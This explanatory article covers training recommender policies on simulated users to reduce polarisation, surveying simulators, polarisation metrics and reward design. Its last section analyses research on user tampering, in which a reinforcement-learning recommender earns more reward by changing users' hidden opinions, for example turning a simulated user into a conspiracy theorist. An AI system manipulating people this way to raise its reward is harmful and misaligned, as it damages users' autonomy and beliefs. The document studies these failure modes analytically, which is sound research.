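# Training recommender systems on simulated users to improve their long-run effects on society

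## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A recommender system, such as Facebook's news feed or YouTube's home page, is software that picks a few items from a very large pool (posts, videos, songs, products) and shows them to someone who usually has not searched for anything in particular. A system's recommender policy is the rule that maps its data about a user to the items it shows next. These policies choose much of what billions of people read and watch, and any effect on opinion may take months or years to appear. One proposal for improving such effects is to build a population of simulated users, let a policy act on it for many simulated weeks, measure the outcome for the population, and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning until that outcome improves. The proposal depends on whether a policy that does well on simulated users will also do well on people.

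### Ranking by predicted engagement

A typical recommender estimates how likely a user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each candidate item. Researchers call such recorded behaviour engagement. The recommender combines the estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring items. X, formerly Twitter, released code for its feed in January 2026, and the trade outlet PPC Land reported that the system ranks everything by predicted probability of engagement.

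Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a survey by academics and platform employees, call most deployed recommenders "myopic" because they rank items by predicting the user's immediate response to the next set. A myopic policy can predict these responses accurately and still miss effects that build up over time. For example, if a user clicks on a video claiming the moon landing was faked, as the recommender predicted, the score includes the click but not what the user believes six months and two thousand videos later. Stray and colleagues estimate that users take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender.

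Short-run metrics can also improve when a system gets worse. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) recounts a case in which poor search results raised the number of distinct queries per user, because people had to search again to find what they wanted. The increase looks like success, but such users go elsewhere in the long run.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for decisions whose consequences arrive later. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Google's simulation platform of the same name, describes a simple simulated example of such a problem. Every item sits on a scale from 0 ("chocolate") to 1 ("kale"). Items near the chocolate end draw a lot of immediate engagement, while those near the kale end draw less but tend to raise the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction is a hidden quantity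 between 0 and 1 that changes slowly, and partly at random, with what the user consumes.

Satisfaction is the *state* here. The item shown is the *action*, the engagement that follows is the *reward*, and the rule by which satisfaction drifts is the *transition*. A *policy* chooses the action from whatever the system can observe. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected return,

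$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ the policy is myopic. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the horizon, the number of future steps that matter, grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a chocolate item earns 10 minutes times current satisfaction, and a kale item earns 6 minutes times current satisfaction. Satisfaction starts at 0.5, and each item moves it a tenth of the way towards 0 (chocolate) or 1 (kale). The first chocolate item earns 5 minutes and the first kale item 3, so a myopic policy shows chocolate and keeps showing it as satisfaction falls. With $\gamma = 0.9$, showing only chocolate has a return of about 26, and showing only kale has a return of about 44. The two returns are equal when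 $\gamma$ is about 0.77.

Slow drift makes this much harder. If each item moves satisfaction only a hundredth of the way, the break-even $\gamma$ rises to 0.97; at a thousandth it is 0.997, a horizon of more than 300 items. Each item's contribution to the eventual change is then tiny compared with the ordinary noise in what people click. Ie and colleagues call this combination of long horizons and weak signal a severe problem for existing methods. To show that the problem is real, they cite field evidence that the quality and number of advertisements changed how people responded to advertising over months, and that more varied recommendations on YouTube shifted engagement slowly and persistently. Opinions are harder to observe than engagement and may well change more slowly.

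A longer horizon is not enough to make a policy benign, because the reward in the chocolate and kale world is still engagement. Stray and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning in recommenders has so far been used largely to raise long-term engagement. A policy trained this way may increase its reward by changing what users want (user tampering). The proposal therefore changes the reward as well as the horizon.

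### The training loop

Put together, the procedure has six steps.

1. Researchers write, or fit to data, a *user model*: a program that predicts how a user reacts to shown items and how the user changes as a result. User models, items, a social network and the rules of the platform together make up the *simulator*.
2. The current policy runs in the simulator. At each step it receives the candidate items and the visible part of a user's state, and it returns a short list, called a slate. A choice model determines what the user picks. A transition model then updates the user's interests or opinions. This repeats across the population for many simulated weeks.
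3. A scoring function turns the resulting society into a reward, for example total engagement minus a penalty for polarisation.
4. The learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and the process returns to step 2.
5. Researchers freeze the policy and run it on simulated users that played no part in training, including some built on different assumptions.
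6. A platform tries the policy on a small group of people and widens the trial only if the results resemble the simulated ones.

Steps 2 to 4 already work in miniature. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, the successor to RecSim, trained a policy on simulated users whose interests move towards a topic after a good item and away from it after a poor one. Some topics have better items on average, so it pays to nudge users towards those topics, at a short-term cost if they are not yet interested. The policy saw only the last 15 items a user had consumed. In each round it served 1,000 users for 100 steps, two items at a time, and a standard algorithm called REINFORCE then adjusted its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

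$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a run and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to slate $a_t$ after history $h_t$. In words: make the slates that occurred in a run more probable, with a weight equal to how well the run went. Engagement per user rose with the number of rounds.

Two gaps separate that exercise from a policy that reduces polarisation. First, the reward was engagement, which the simulator can attribute to each user separately, while polarisation is a property of a population. The policy would have to learn about a hundred thousand separate slates from a single score for the whole society, even though most of those slates had almost no effect on the score. Second, Ie and colleagues state that the original RecSim treats a recommender's interactions with one user as having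 no effect on any other. Users in that simulator therefore cannot persuade one another. RecSim NG removed that restriction.

For step 5, RecSim has a separate evaluation phase that can draw fresh users and swap in a different choice model. Ie and colleagues report one such check on a method for recommending whole slates. The method still outperformed myopic policies when the simulated users chose by a different rule from the one it assumed. The check is useful, but the altered users differed in one assumption and otherwise reflected the same designers' idea of a user.

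### Why live tests are a poor substitute

Platforms can already measure what a new policy does with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare averages. This works well for clicks but has several weaknesses for slow social effects, most obviously the time it takes. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* reports that tests at one company usually ran for several months, that detecting some effects with confidence can take a sample of millions of users, and that some companies test mostly on new users because experiments on existing ones are risky. Reinforcement learning needs to try a great many variants, which would be impractical if each one took a few months to test.

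Even a long test can give a misleading picture of an algorithm's later effects. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses what happens when groups of users leave a service at different rates. A new algorithm that helps one group a lot and harms another slightly may do better in the test but be harmful in the long run, because the mix of remaining users slowly changes.

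A more serious problem is that users influence one another. A platform wants to know the difference between giving everybody the new policy and giving everybody the old one, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect. An A/B test estimates this by comparing two groups that live in the same society. Users in the control group see posts that their friends in the treatment group liked or commented on, and both policies may learn from the same data, so each group is partly exposed to the other's policy. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) makes the same point about friend suggestions, where the standard assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else fails. Statistical methods can partly correct for this. A platform can also randomise whole countries instead of individuals, but then it has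 few units to compare. Polarisation is close to the worst case, because if one user in a hundred gets a calmer feed, the people around that user mostly still have the old one.

A test that goes badly also affects real people. The platform can restore the old ranking in minutes, but it has no comparable way to restore their friendships or beliefs.

Live tests are still necessary because only they can measure the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between a policy's results in the simulator and its results with real users. But live trials are scarce and risky, so the proposal is to search widely in simulation first, then test only a few candidate policies on real users.

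### Where the idea came from

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for the effective altruism community, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argued that popular recommenders are optimized for clicks and time spent because those are easy to measure, although they are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They also argued that the side effects on users and society are hard to measure. They suggested better learning from human feedback, better interfaces and stronger incentives for companies, but not simulation. One commenter found almost no solid evidence of harm in the essay and warned that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence was weak but holding that their main argument did not depend on it. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked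 how anyone would measure alignment with users' interests. Both objections apply to training on simulated users, because the reward has to be measured and the user model has to be built on some assumption about how feeds affect people.

RecSim came out the same year with a narrower purpose. Its announcement, *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), describes a problem with logged data, the records of what an earlier policy showed and how users responded. These records leave out many of the factors behind users' choices, so they do not easily support predictions about a very different policy. A simulator can be used to predict the effects of such a policy, under its own assumptions, before anyone runs a live experiment. Ie and colleagues wanted simple, stylised users that isolate one aspect of behaviour, and wrote that they "do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed in live systems."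 By 2021, Mladenov and colleagues, now including Vendrov, still saw simulation mainly as a way to explore and compare, but added that RecSim NG might also generate training data for live recommenders.

Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, introduced the goal of reducing polarisation, which neither platform had set out to do. Stray did not think algorithm-driven social media was a primary driver of polarisation at the country level, but saw it as a useful place to intervene in societies that are already divided. The paper recommends monitoring polarisation continuously, and suggests that polarisation measures may need to be part of the objective itself, so that optimisation does not create conflict as a side effect. The abstract of the journal version also warns that any metric may do harm once it becomes a target. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation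 Systems over Social Networks* (2026) later included polarisation in its objective. That objective rewards a match between recommendations and users' opinions, as a stand-in for engagement, and penalises both polarisation and large departures from how opinions would have moved without the recommender. The platform chooses the weights on those terms according to its values.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, written by Carvalho (2021) as a student, is the closest early version of the whole proposal. Carvalho argued that testing alternative reward functions on real users is costly, risky and arguably unethical, and that researchers should instead train policies on different rewards in a simulated society and compare the outcomes. In Carvalho's toy society, users are points in a network who play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperation game, with their neighbours. They copy neighbours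 who do well and try to replace neighbours who cheat, and the recommender proposes the replacements. The recommender is rewarded either for the number of cooperators at the end of a run or for the number of replacements, which stands in for engagement. Because users want a new neighbour only when the present one cheats, a society full of cheats produces a lot of engagement. Policies trained for engagement generally left the society worse off than policies trained for cooperation, though not always.

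Three years later, Stray and colleagues still listed optimisation for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems. They write that product teams handle such outcomes by hand, monitoring richer feedback, usually about purchases, subscriptions or retention, and adjusting the algorithm. Reinforcement learning might adjust the algorithm for each user, whereas a team can only adjust it based on totals, but it would need measures of each user's outcomes that are accurate and easy to obtain.

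### Describing, comparing and training

Researchers use simulators for three different jobs, and a simulator good enough for one can be useless for another.

The most modest use of simulated users is to describe what effects a recommender could have. *T-RECS* (2021) is a software toolkit for such studies, which do not always need lifelike users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) recommends purpose-built test users, including extreme ones, to reveal the range of behaviour a system can show. The cause of an effect is easy to misidentify. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated networks of 100 agents run by language models and found higher polarisation under every kind of recommendation tested than without recommendation. But recommendation had also increased the number of posts each agent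 saw, and equalising that number reduced the difference without eliminating it.

Comparing policies that have already been designed is a more demanding use of simulation. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, distinguishes understanding a current system from estimating what a change would do. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses simulated agents for the second task, showing them recommendations from several standard algorithms page by page. Mladenov and colleagues compared policies by simulating 2,000 users and 80 content providers over 300 periods, with providers making less when few people consumed their work. A myopic policy produced an average cumulative benefit of 130.77 per user. A policy that moderately boosted neglected providers produced 161.34, about 23 per cent more. Stronger boosts did worse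 because they recommended items too far from users' interests.

A simulator used only to compare candidates can be wrong about the size of every effect, as long as it ranks the candidates correctly. Even the ranking can be hard to get right, because it can depend on a single assumption about users. Ie and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, against a greedy rule that knew how the average simulated user chooses. When users had strong tastes for particular topics, Q-learning did better, with clicks on 20.16 per cent of recommendations against 17.56 per cent for the greedy rule. It did worse when those tastes were weak, with 8.24 per cent against 9.59 per cent.

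Training a new policy, as Carvalho did and as *PolicySim* (2026) does for platform interventions among language-model agents, is the most demanding use of a simulator, because the simulator has to be accurate even for policies that nobody has thought of yet. Optimisation searches an enormous set of policies for the highest simulated score, and some policies score highly only because the user model mispredicts how people would respond to them. Such errors are less likely to affect a comparison of five candidates than thousands of rounds of training, which push the policy towards them.

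## How polarisation and conspiracy amplification are turned into numbers

Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, so using it to reduce polarisation requires a formula for polarisation. Researchers have not settled on one. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine phenomena that go by that name and note that their list is incomplete. The choice of formula matters more in training than in descriptive research, because the algorithm keeps changing the policy in whatever way improves the score, even if nobody wanted the change.

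Polarisation can mean issue polarisation, which is the distance between groups on policy questions, or affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. A simple simulated user has an opinion but no feelings about other users, so issue polarisation is much easier to compute in a simulator.

### Measures of opinion

Give each of $n$ users an opinion $x_i$ between -1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for). *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, lists other formats, from yes-or-no to eleven-point survey scales. The most familiar measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion $\bar{x}$:

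$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Variance is 0 when everyone agrees and highest (1 on this scale) when half the population is at each end. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) treats these two properties as standard conditions for any measure of polarisation.

Another candidate is the share of users at the extremes, meaning those whose opinion is at least some cut-off $\tau$ away from neutral:

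$$S_\tau = \frac{\text{number of users with } |x_i| \ge \tau}{n}$$

This measure is closer to what worries people about radicalisation, but it fails the first condition. If everybody moves to 1, the share is 100 per cent, even though nobody disagrees.

Suppose a designer has to choose between two policies for 100 users. Policy A leaves 50 users at -0.5 and 50 at 0.5. Policy B leaves 80 at 0 and 10 at each end of the scale.

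| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | More polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| Share at the extremes, cut-off 0.8 | 0% | 20% | B |
| Share at the extremes, cut-off 0.5 | 100% | 20% | A |
| Spread (highest opinion minus lowest) | 1 | 2 | B |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1 | 0.2 | A |

Policy A produces two moderate camps with nobody in between, and policy B produces a large middle with two fringes. B is better when measured by variance. A is better when measured by the share of users at the extremes, unless the designer sets the cut-off at 0.5, which makes B better again. None of these rankings is wrong, since someone who fears political deadlock might well choose B and someone who fears violence might choose A.

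The bimodality coefficient, in the last row of the table, measures whether opinion has two peaks. In a large population it is $(g^2+1)/(k+3)$, where $g$ is the skewness of the distribution (how lopsided it is) and $k$ its excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Researchers usually read a value above about 0.55 as a sign of two peaks. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) found that the coefficient often scores a lopsided distribution with one peak as strongly two-peaked. This is a serious fault for debates such as vaccination, where one side is much larger.

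*The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) points out that variance also falls when the people within each camp move closer together, even though tighter camps are normally a sign of more polarisation. If policy A's users had started with 25 at each of -0.7, -0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, the variance would have fallen from 0.29, and the policy would have earned a reward for packing each side into a single position.

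*SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, recommends reading such measures as complementary diagnostics. This is sensible advice for describing a society, but a training run needs a single number, so a designer who uses several measures must decide how much weight to give each.

### Measures of contact and exposure

None of these formulas takes account of who talks to whom. Disagreement between network neighbours does:

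$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The sum runs over linked pairs of users, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of a link. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) gives a small example in which $D$ and polarisation move in opposite directions. Two people have a fixed inner opinion of 0 and a third has one of 1. A recommender may add one link, after which each linked person expresses the average of their own inner opinion and the other's expressed opinion. Linking the two who agree changes nothing, so disagreement is 0 and polarisation (here the sum of squared distances from the mean) is 0.667. Linking one of them to the third person moves that pair's expressed opinions to 1/3 and 2/3. Polarisation falls to 0.222, but disagreement rises to 0.111 because two people who differ are now linked.

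A policy rewarded only for low disagreement would therefore keep people who differ apart. Musco and colleagues minimise the sum of the two quantities instead. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of metrics, gives a related formula under the name "polarisation". The formula adds up the distances between linked users and divides the total by the square of the number of users. Removing a link doesn't change the divisor, so a platform could improve its score by deleting friendships between people who disagree.

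The same split between dispersion and segregation appears in much larger simulations. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran 991 simulated societies of 100 language-model agents and varied the mix of personalities. Societies with more varied personalities had more dispersed opinions but were less segregated into camps, while the uniform societies were echo chambers in which everyone agreed. Penalising dispersion alone would therefore give the echo chambers the better score.

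Exposure measures leave opinions out altogether and describe the feed. The simplest is the cross-cutting share, the fraction of the items a user sees that come from the other side. Entropy is more general:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of the feed in category $k$. A feed split evenly between two sides has an entropy of 1, and a feed split 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47. Wang and colleagues also define an "isolation index" that adds the distance between a user's belief and the average item in the feed to the variety of the feed. Despite the name, low values mean more isolation, so a designer who put the index into a reward as a penalty would be training the policy to isolate people.

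Exposure is the most convenient of these quantities to measure, because platforms have an exact record of what they showed. It is also the furthest from the outcome people care about. Stray concluded from studies of online conflict that showing people more content from the other side can worsen polarisation under some conditions, and that selecting for civility as well as diversity may work better.

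### What behaviour reveals and what needs a survey

A simulator stores every user's opinion, so it can calculate any of these formulas directly, whereas a platform has to estimate opinions from users' behaviour. Wang and colleagues list the usual methods, which include the sentiment of the articles a user shares, the stance of the posts they like, and classifiers trained on labelled political text. The platform can then use these estimates to calculate variance, the share of users at the extremes and neighbour disagreement.

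When opinions are estimated from users' behaviour, the recommender's policy can change the estimates by changing what users see. If a new policy shows fewer partisan posts, users will like fewer of them, and their estimated opinions will drift towards the centre even if nobody has changed their mind. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2018) is an extreme case because it defines polarisation as the variability, across users, of the ratings that the recommender itself predicts. Under that definition, adjusting the predictions can reduce measured polarisation before any user has seen anything new.

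Affective polarisation is harder to read from behaviour, since people can dislike the other side without posting about it. The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers commonly take the average gap between the two ratings:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(t_i^{\text{own}} - t_i^{\text{other}}\right)$$

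where $t_i^{\text{own}}$ and $t_i^{\text{other}}$ are user $i$'s ratings of their own side and the other side. The movements in this quantity are small. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray described an experiment in which people subscribed to news sources from the other side for a month. Affective polarisation fell by one point, compared with a long-run rise in the United States of about half a point a year. One person's answer could easily vary by more than that from day to day, so a platform would need a large sample to see the effect, and it would have to wait weeks for each measurement.

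The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an essay that Stray co-wrote, reports that platforms have usually judged conflict-related changes by content-moderation metrics, such as hate speech, angry reactions and suspended accounts. These metrics don't distinguish healthy arguments from destructive ones. The essay recommends combining surveys with data on content and engagement, because each source has different errors. As an example of what surveys can add, it cites a research project that tested interventions against eight outcomes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for partisan violence.

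Training requires far more measurements than any survey could supply, so the reward would probably come from a model that predicts survey answers from behaviour. Stray told Hendrix that platforms may eventually model how particular items polarise or depolarise particular people and then optimise for the prediction, which he called "kind of a scary thought". The policy could also exploit errors in this second learned model, as well as those in the user model.

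### Measuring conspiracy content

Conspiracy content needs its own measures because it can be widespread in a society that isn't polarised. If everyone believed the moon landing was faked, the variance of opinion on the subject would be zero.

The most direct measure is the share $q$ of recommendations that go to conspiracy items, which is also the kind of figure that outside audits of platforms tend to report. A high share does not show that the policy is responsible, since users may have asked for the material. Amplification therefore compares the share with a baseline:

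$$A = \frac{q_{\text{policy}}}{q_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Measured amplification depends on the baseline. If conspiracy items make up 1 per cent of a policy's recommendations and 0.5 per cent of a chronological feed, the policy amplifies them by a factor of 2 relative to that feed. If they make up 2 per cent of a feed of the most-shared posts, the same policy halves their share relative to that baseline. A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it shows posts from accounts the user follows, and earlier recommendations may have suggested some of those accounts. Simulators have an advantage in making these comparisons because they can run the policy and the baseline on identical populations from the same starting point.

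Both measures require labelled items, and even small labelling errors can badly distort the results when the target is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of recommendations are conspiracy items, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of everything else. It will flag 2.9 per cent of recommendations, and more than two thirds of those will be false alarms. A policy that removed every conspiracy item would only bring the measured share down to 2 per cent. To reduce it further, training would have to remove harmless items that resemble conspiracy content, such as videos that debunk it. Training could also lower the measured share by favouring the kinds of conspiracy items that the classifier misses.

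Better classifiers would not settle what the label means. Some theories that once sounded paranoid turned out to be true, and satire repeats claims it does not endorse. As a political example, Stray told Hendrix that many Americans would not call the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 an insurrection, and that people on both sides care a great deal about the word. A platform could avoid labelling individual items by showing news only from a few vetted organisations. Stray objected that most of those would belong to one political side, and that the rule would remove good small outlets along with bad ones.

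The quantity of real interest is the change in belief. If $\bar{b}$ is the average strength of belief in a conspiracy claim, the effect of a policy is

$$\Delta = (\bar{b}_{\text{after}} - \bar{b}_{\text{before}})_{\text{policy}} - (\bar{b}_{\text{after}} - \bar{b}_{\text{before}})_{\text{baseline}}$$

Measuring changes in belief requires a survey before and after, with a comparison group. Wang and colleagues describe a behavioural proxy, which gives a user who has liked $x$ conspiracy posts and $y$ science posts a score of $(x-y)/(x+y)$. Nine conspiracy likes and one science like give 0.8. A user with no science likes scores 1 whether they have liked one conspiracy post or five hundred. Likes at least record a reaction, which exposure alone does not. People also watch conspiracy videos to laugh at them, and many viewers already believed the claim.

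In a simulator this distinction can disappear. A common rule for updating beliefs, which Wang and colleagues also give, is

$$b_i(t+1) = b_i(t) + \eta\,\big(\mu_i(t) - b_i(t)\big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average position of the user's feed and $\eta$ is the user's susceptibility. A user who starts at 0 and sees a feed averaging 0.5 reaches 0.33 after ten steps if $\eta$ is 0.1, but only 0.05 if $\eta$ is 0.01. The designer has decided in advance that exposure changes belief, and by how much. No amount of training in that simulator could reveal that real users are unmoved.

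### Penalty or constraint

A platform will still want engagement, so the societal measure has to share the reward with it. The usual form is a weighted penalty:

$$R = E - \lambda P$$

where $E$ is engagement, $P$ is the chosen measure of harm and $\lambda$ is the weight. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) joins clicks and polarisation in this way, on the assumption that users' opinions settle before the recommender acts again. Carroll and colleagues penalise something different, namely shifts in users' preferences away from those expected under a trusted baseline. The alternative is a constraint, which maximises $E$ among the policies that keep $P$ below a limit.

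A weighted penalty and a constraint behave differently when engagement changes. Suppose policy A gets 60 minutes of use per person per day with a variance of 0.25, and policy B gets 58 minutes with a variance of 0.20. If the reward is minutes minus $\lambda$ times variance, B scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above 40, meaning the platform would give up more than 40 minutes to reduce variance by 1. At $\lambda = 50$, B wins by 48.0 to 47.5. If a new video format then adds 5 minutes to A alone, A wins by 52.5 to 48.0 and the platform accepts the extra polarisation. Under a constraint that variance must stay below 0.22, B remains the only permitted choice however much engagement A gets. If harm is instead measured as the share at the extremes with a cut-off of 0.8, A has more engagement and less harm even without the new format, so B loses at every value of $\lambda$.

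A constraint has drawbacks too. It does not reward further improvement once a policy is within the limit, and if no policy can meet the limit, training cannot produce an acceptable one. Someone also has to decide how much variance is tolerable, which is an odd thing to have to decide. A limit relative to a baseline, such as "no more polarised than under a chronological feed", is at least easier to explain.

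The wording of a constraint can also determine which users see less of what they like. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) first analyse a rule that no user's mix of content may differ too much from the average mix. If 80 users like only one kind of content, 20 like only another, and the permitted difference is 20 percentage points, the policy with the most engagement shows the majority only what it likes and shows the minority its preferred content only a quarter of the time. Borgs and colleagues therefore propose that each user must see each category at least some fraction as often as the average user does. With that fraction at one half, the majority sees 10 per cent minority content and the minority sees 40 per cent majority content, so both groups give up some of what they like, though the minority still gives up more.

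They also write the same rule as a penalty on the platform, proportional to each shortfall. In one version, an auditor sees only the items that users received and applies the penalty at the end of the period. All of these rules concern exposure, which a policy controls directly. A policy affects polarisation only indirectly, and in a simulator the user model determines whether a limit on polarisation holds. A policy that stays within the limit in simulation may exceed it with real people.

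### Who may choose the target

Any reward of this kind commits a platform to moving people's opinions in some direction. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a policy trained to depolarise simulated users moved their beliefs into two large peaks near -0.25 and 0.25. With real users, a private company would be shifting the political opinions of millions of people to positions that resulted from an engineer's formula. The objection is that nobody has the authority to do this, and it would still apply if the simulator were more accurate.

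Hendrix put a version of it to Stray, asking why anyone should want an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that freedom to read and post has to be balanced against other values, including a working democracy, and that trying to influence people is not illegitimate in itself, since education and public health do it too. Stray also argued that no option is neutral, because current feeds already affect people, and an algorithm trained for engagement may learn to increase it by stoking division. This is a good argument against keeping current feeds, but it does not establish who is entitled to choose the replacement.

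Stray's main answer draws on conflict transformation, an approach from professional peacebuilding that tries to make conflict constructive instead of ending it, so the target should not be agreement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that conflict helps societies improve and is sometimes necessary for justice. It says that platforms are not equipped to judge which side is right, and that suppressing all conflict would be "authoritarian pacification". The essay treats affective polarisation as the reasonable place to start, because issue polarisation is not necessarily a problem.

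That position rules out many of the mathematical measures of polarisation. A policy rewarded for low variance in opinion scores best when everybody agrees, which Stray does not want. The share of people at the extremes is hardly a better measure, since it would once have included campaigners for votes for women. That leaves mostly affective polarisation, which platforms find hardest to measure. Even warmth towards the other side is a disputable target, because people may have good reasons to feel cold towards a party that wants to take away their rights. Stray takes this objection seriously and answers that a functioning democracy needs both justice and peace.

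A partial alternative is bridging, or ranking items by whether people on different sides approve of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems* says the aim is not to eliminate conflict or make everyone alike. Bridging can use data on people's behaviour, and a form of it is used in Community Notes, the system on X that attaches user-written corrections to posts. But approval across groups does not directly show whether a conflict has become more constructive, so it still needs to be checked against another measure.

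The essay on conflict also warns that an imperfect metric can help "as long as it is not used strongly as a model objective". This applies to the whole proposal, because training against a polarisation score for thousands of rounds is a very strong use of it. The warning is hard to reconcile with Stray's earlier suggestion that such measures may belong in the objective. Using the metric as a constraint partly reconciles them, because the system gets no reward for improving the metric further once the limit is met.

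The essay argues that society should choose, not the platforms, through public metrics that outside groups have agreed in advance. This is difficult in practice. When Stray and colleagues drew up a list of values for recommenders, they invited people from roughly 100 organisations to a workshop, and about 40 responded. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all the participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues did not present their list as universal, and they count processes for defining values and resolving trade-offs among the field's open problems.

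Borgs and colleagues propose a rule that requires less agreement than an earlier scheme, in which a regulator had to fix the permitted amount of every type of content. They expect that fixing those amounts would be divisive. Their rule sets a minimum that depends on what the population as a whole is seeing, so nobody has to decide how much political news is the right amount, although somebody still has to define the categories and set the fraction.

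Users could also set $\lambda$ for their own feeds, for example with a slider. This works better for exposure diversity, where the choice mostly affects the person who makes it, than for polarisation. The users who most enjoy partisan fights would probably be the first to turn the setting down, and that would affect everyone else. A more basic problem, which Stray and colleagues list as unsolved, is designing controls that people actually use.

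## What mathematical analysis shows about incentives and model error

Before anyone trains a recommender, mathematical analysis can show what behaviour a chosen reward favours and how far a simulated score can be from the real one. The results are discouraging on both counts, although they describe only what can happen.

### Why a long horizon favours changing the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. In the simplest version, the recommended item affects the user's recorded behaviour, which determines the reward. The diagram also needs to include the user's hidden opinions and interests, which affect later clicks and which recommendations can change. The paper gives the example of two students, Alice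 and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

Adding hidden opinion creates a new route from the policy's action to its reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{hidden opinion} \to \text{later behaviour} \to \text{reward}$$

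Designers want the policy to earn reward by finding items the user already likes. The policy can also earn reward by changing the user's opinions, and an algorithm that maximises total reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If people with strong opinions click more reliably, the policy can earn more in total by showing items that get fewer clicks now but strengthen users' opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a policy can change users' hidden opinions and doing so would increase its expected reward. A trained policy "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A policy may not exploit learnable tampering, because the training algorithm may never find it, but a policy they trained on simulated users did.

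In a simulator, researchers can easily remove the effect of recommendations on users' opinions, train the recommender again and compare the two policies. Nobody can run that comparison on real people, which is a good argument for having a simulator, even one that is too crude to train a policy for deployment.

However, both definitions apply whether or not the change is good for the user. A policy that shows people kale because they will be more satisfied later would count as exploiting user tampering. So would a policy trained to reduce polarisation, because its purpose is to change opinions. The diagram can show that a policy works by changing people, but someone still has to judge whether the policy should change them.

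Kasirzadeh and Evans also ask whether existing remedies for a similar problem, reward tampering, would help. In reward tampering, a system has an adjustable estimate of what its designers want and can raise its score by corrupting that estimate. A recommender's reward is usually a fixed formula, such as one point per click, and the policy raises its score by changing the user instead. Several remedies for reward tampering assume that what the system observes next does not depend on the hidden quantity being estimated. This assumption fails for recommenders, because clicks depend on the user's opinions and a recommender could not learn anything without them.

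One remedy could in principle apply here too. The designers would first model what the user likes, then reward the policy for the engagement this model predicts instead of the engagement it gets. The policy would then get no extra reward for changing the user's tastes. But if a user became interested in politics independently, the system would keep relying on the old tastes and rarely show political content. To fix this, the designers would need to know how the user's tastes would have changed without the recommender, which is hard to find out.

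Whether a system gains from influencing a user can depend on how many steps ahead it plans, which is called its horizon. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy item, so the system loses 100 points, but once he has changed he values each further item at 100. The system makes up the loss at the second step and comes out ahead from the third. They also prove a general version for a simple class of problems, in which the user can change only once and cannot change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough.

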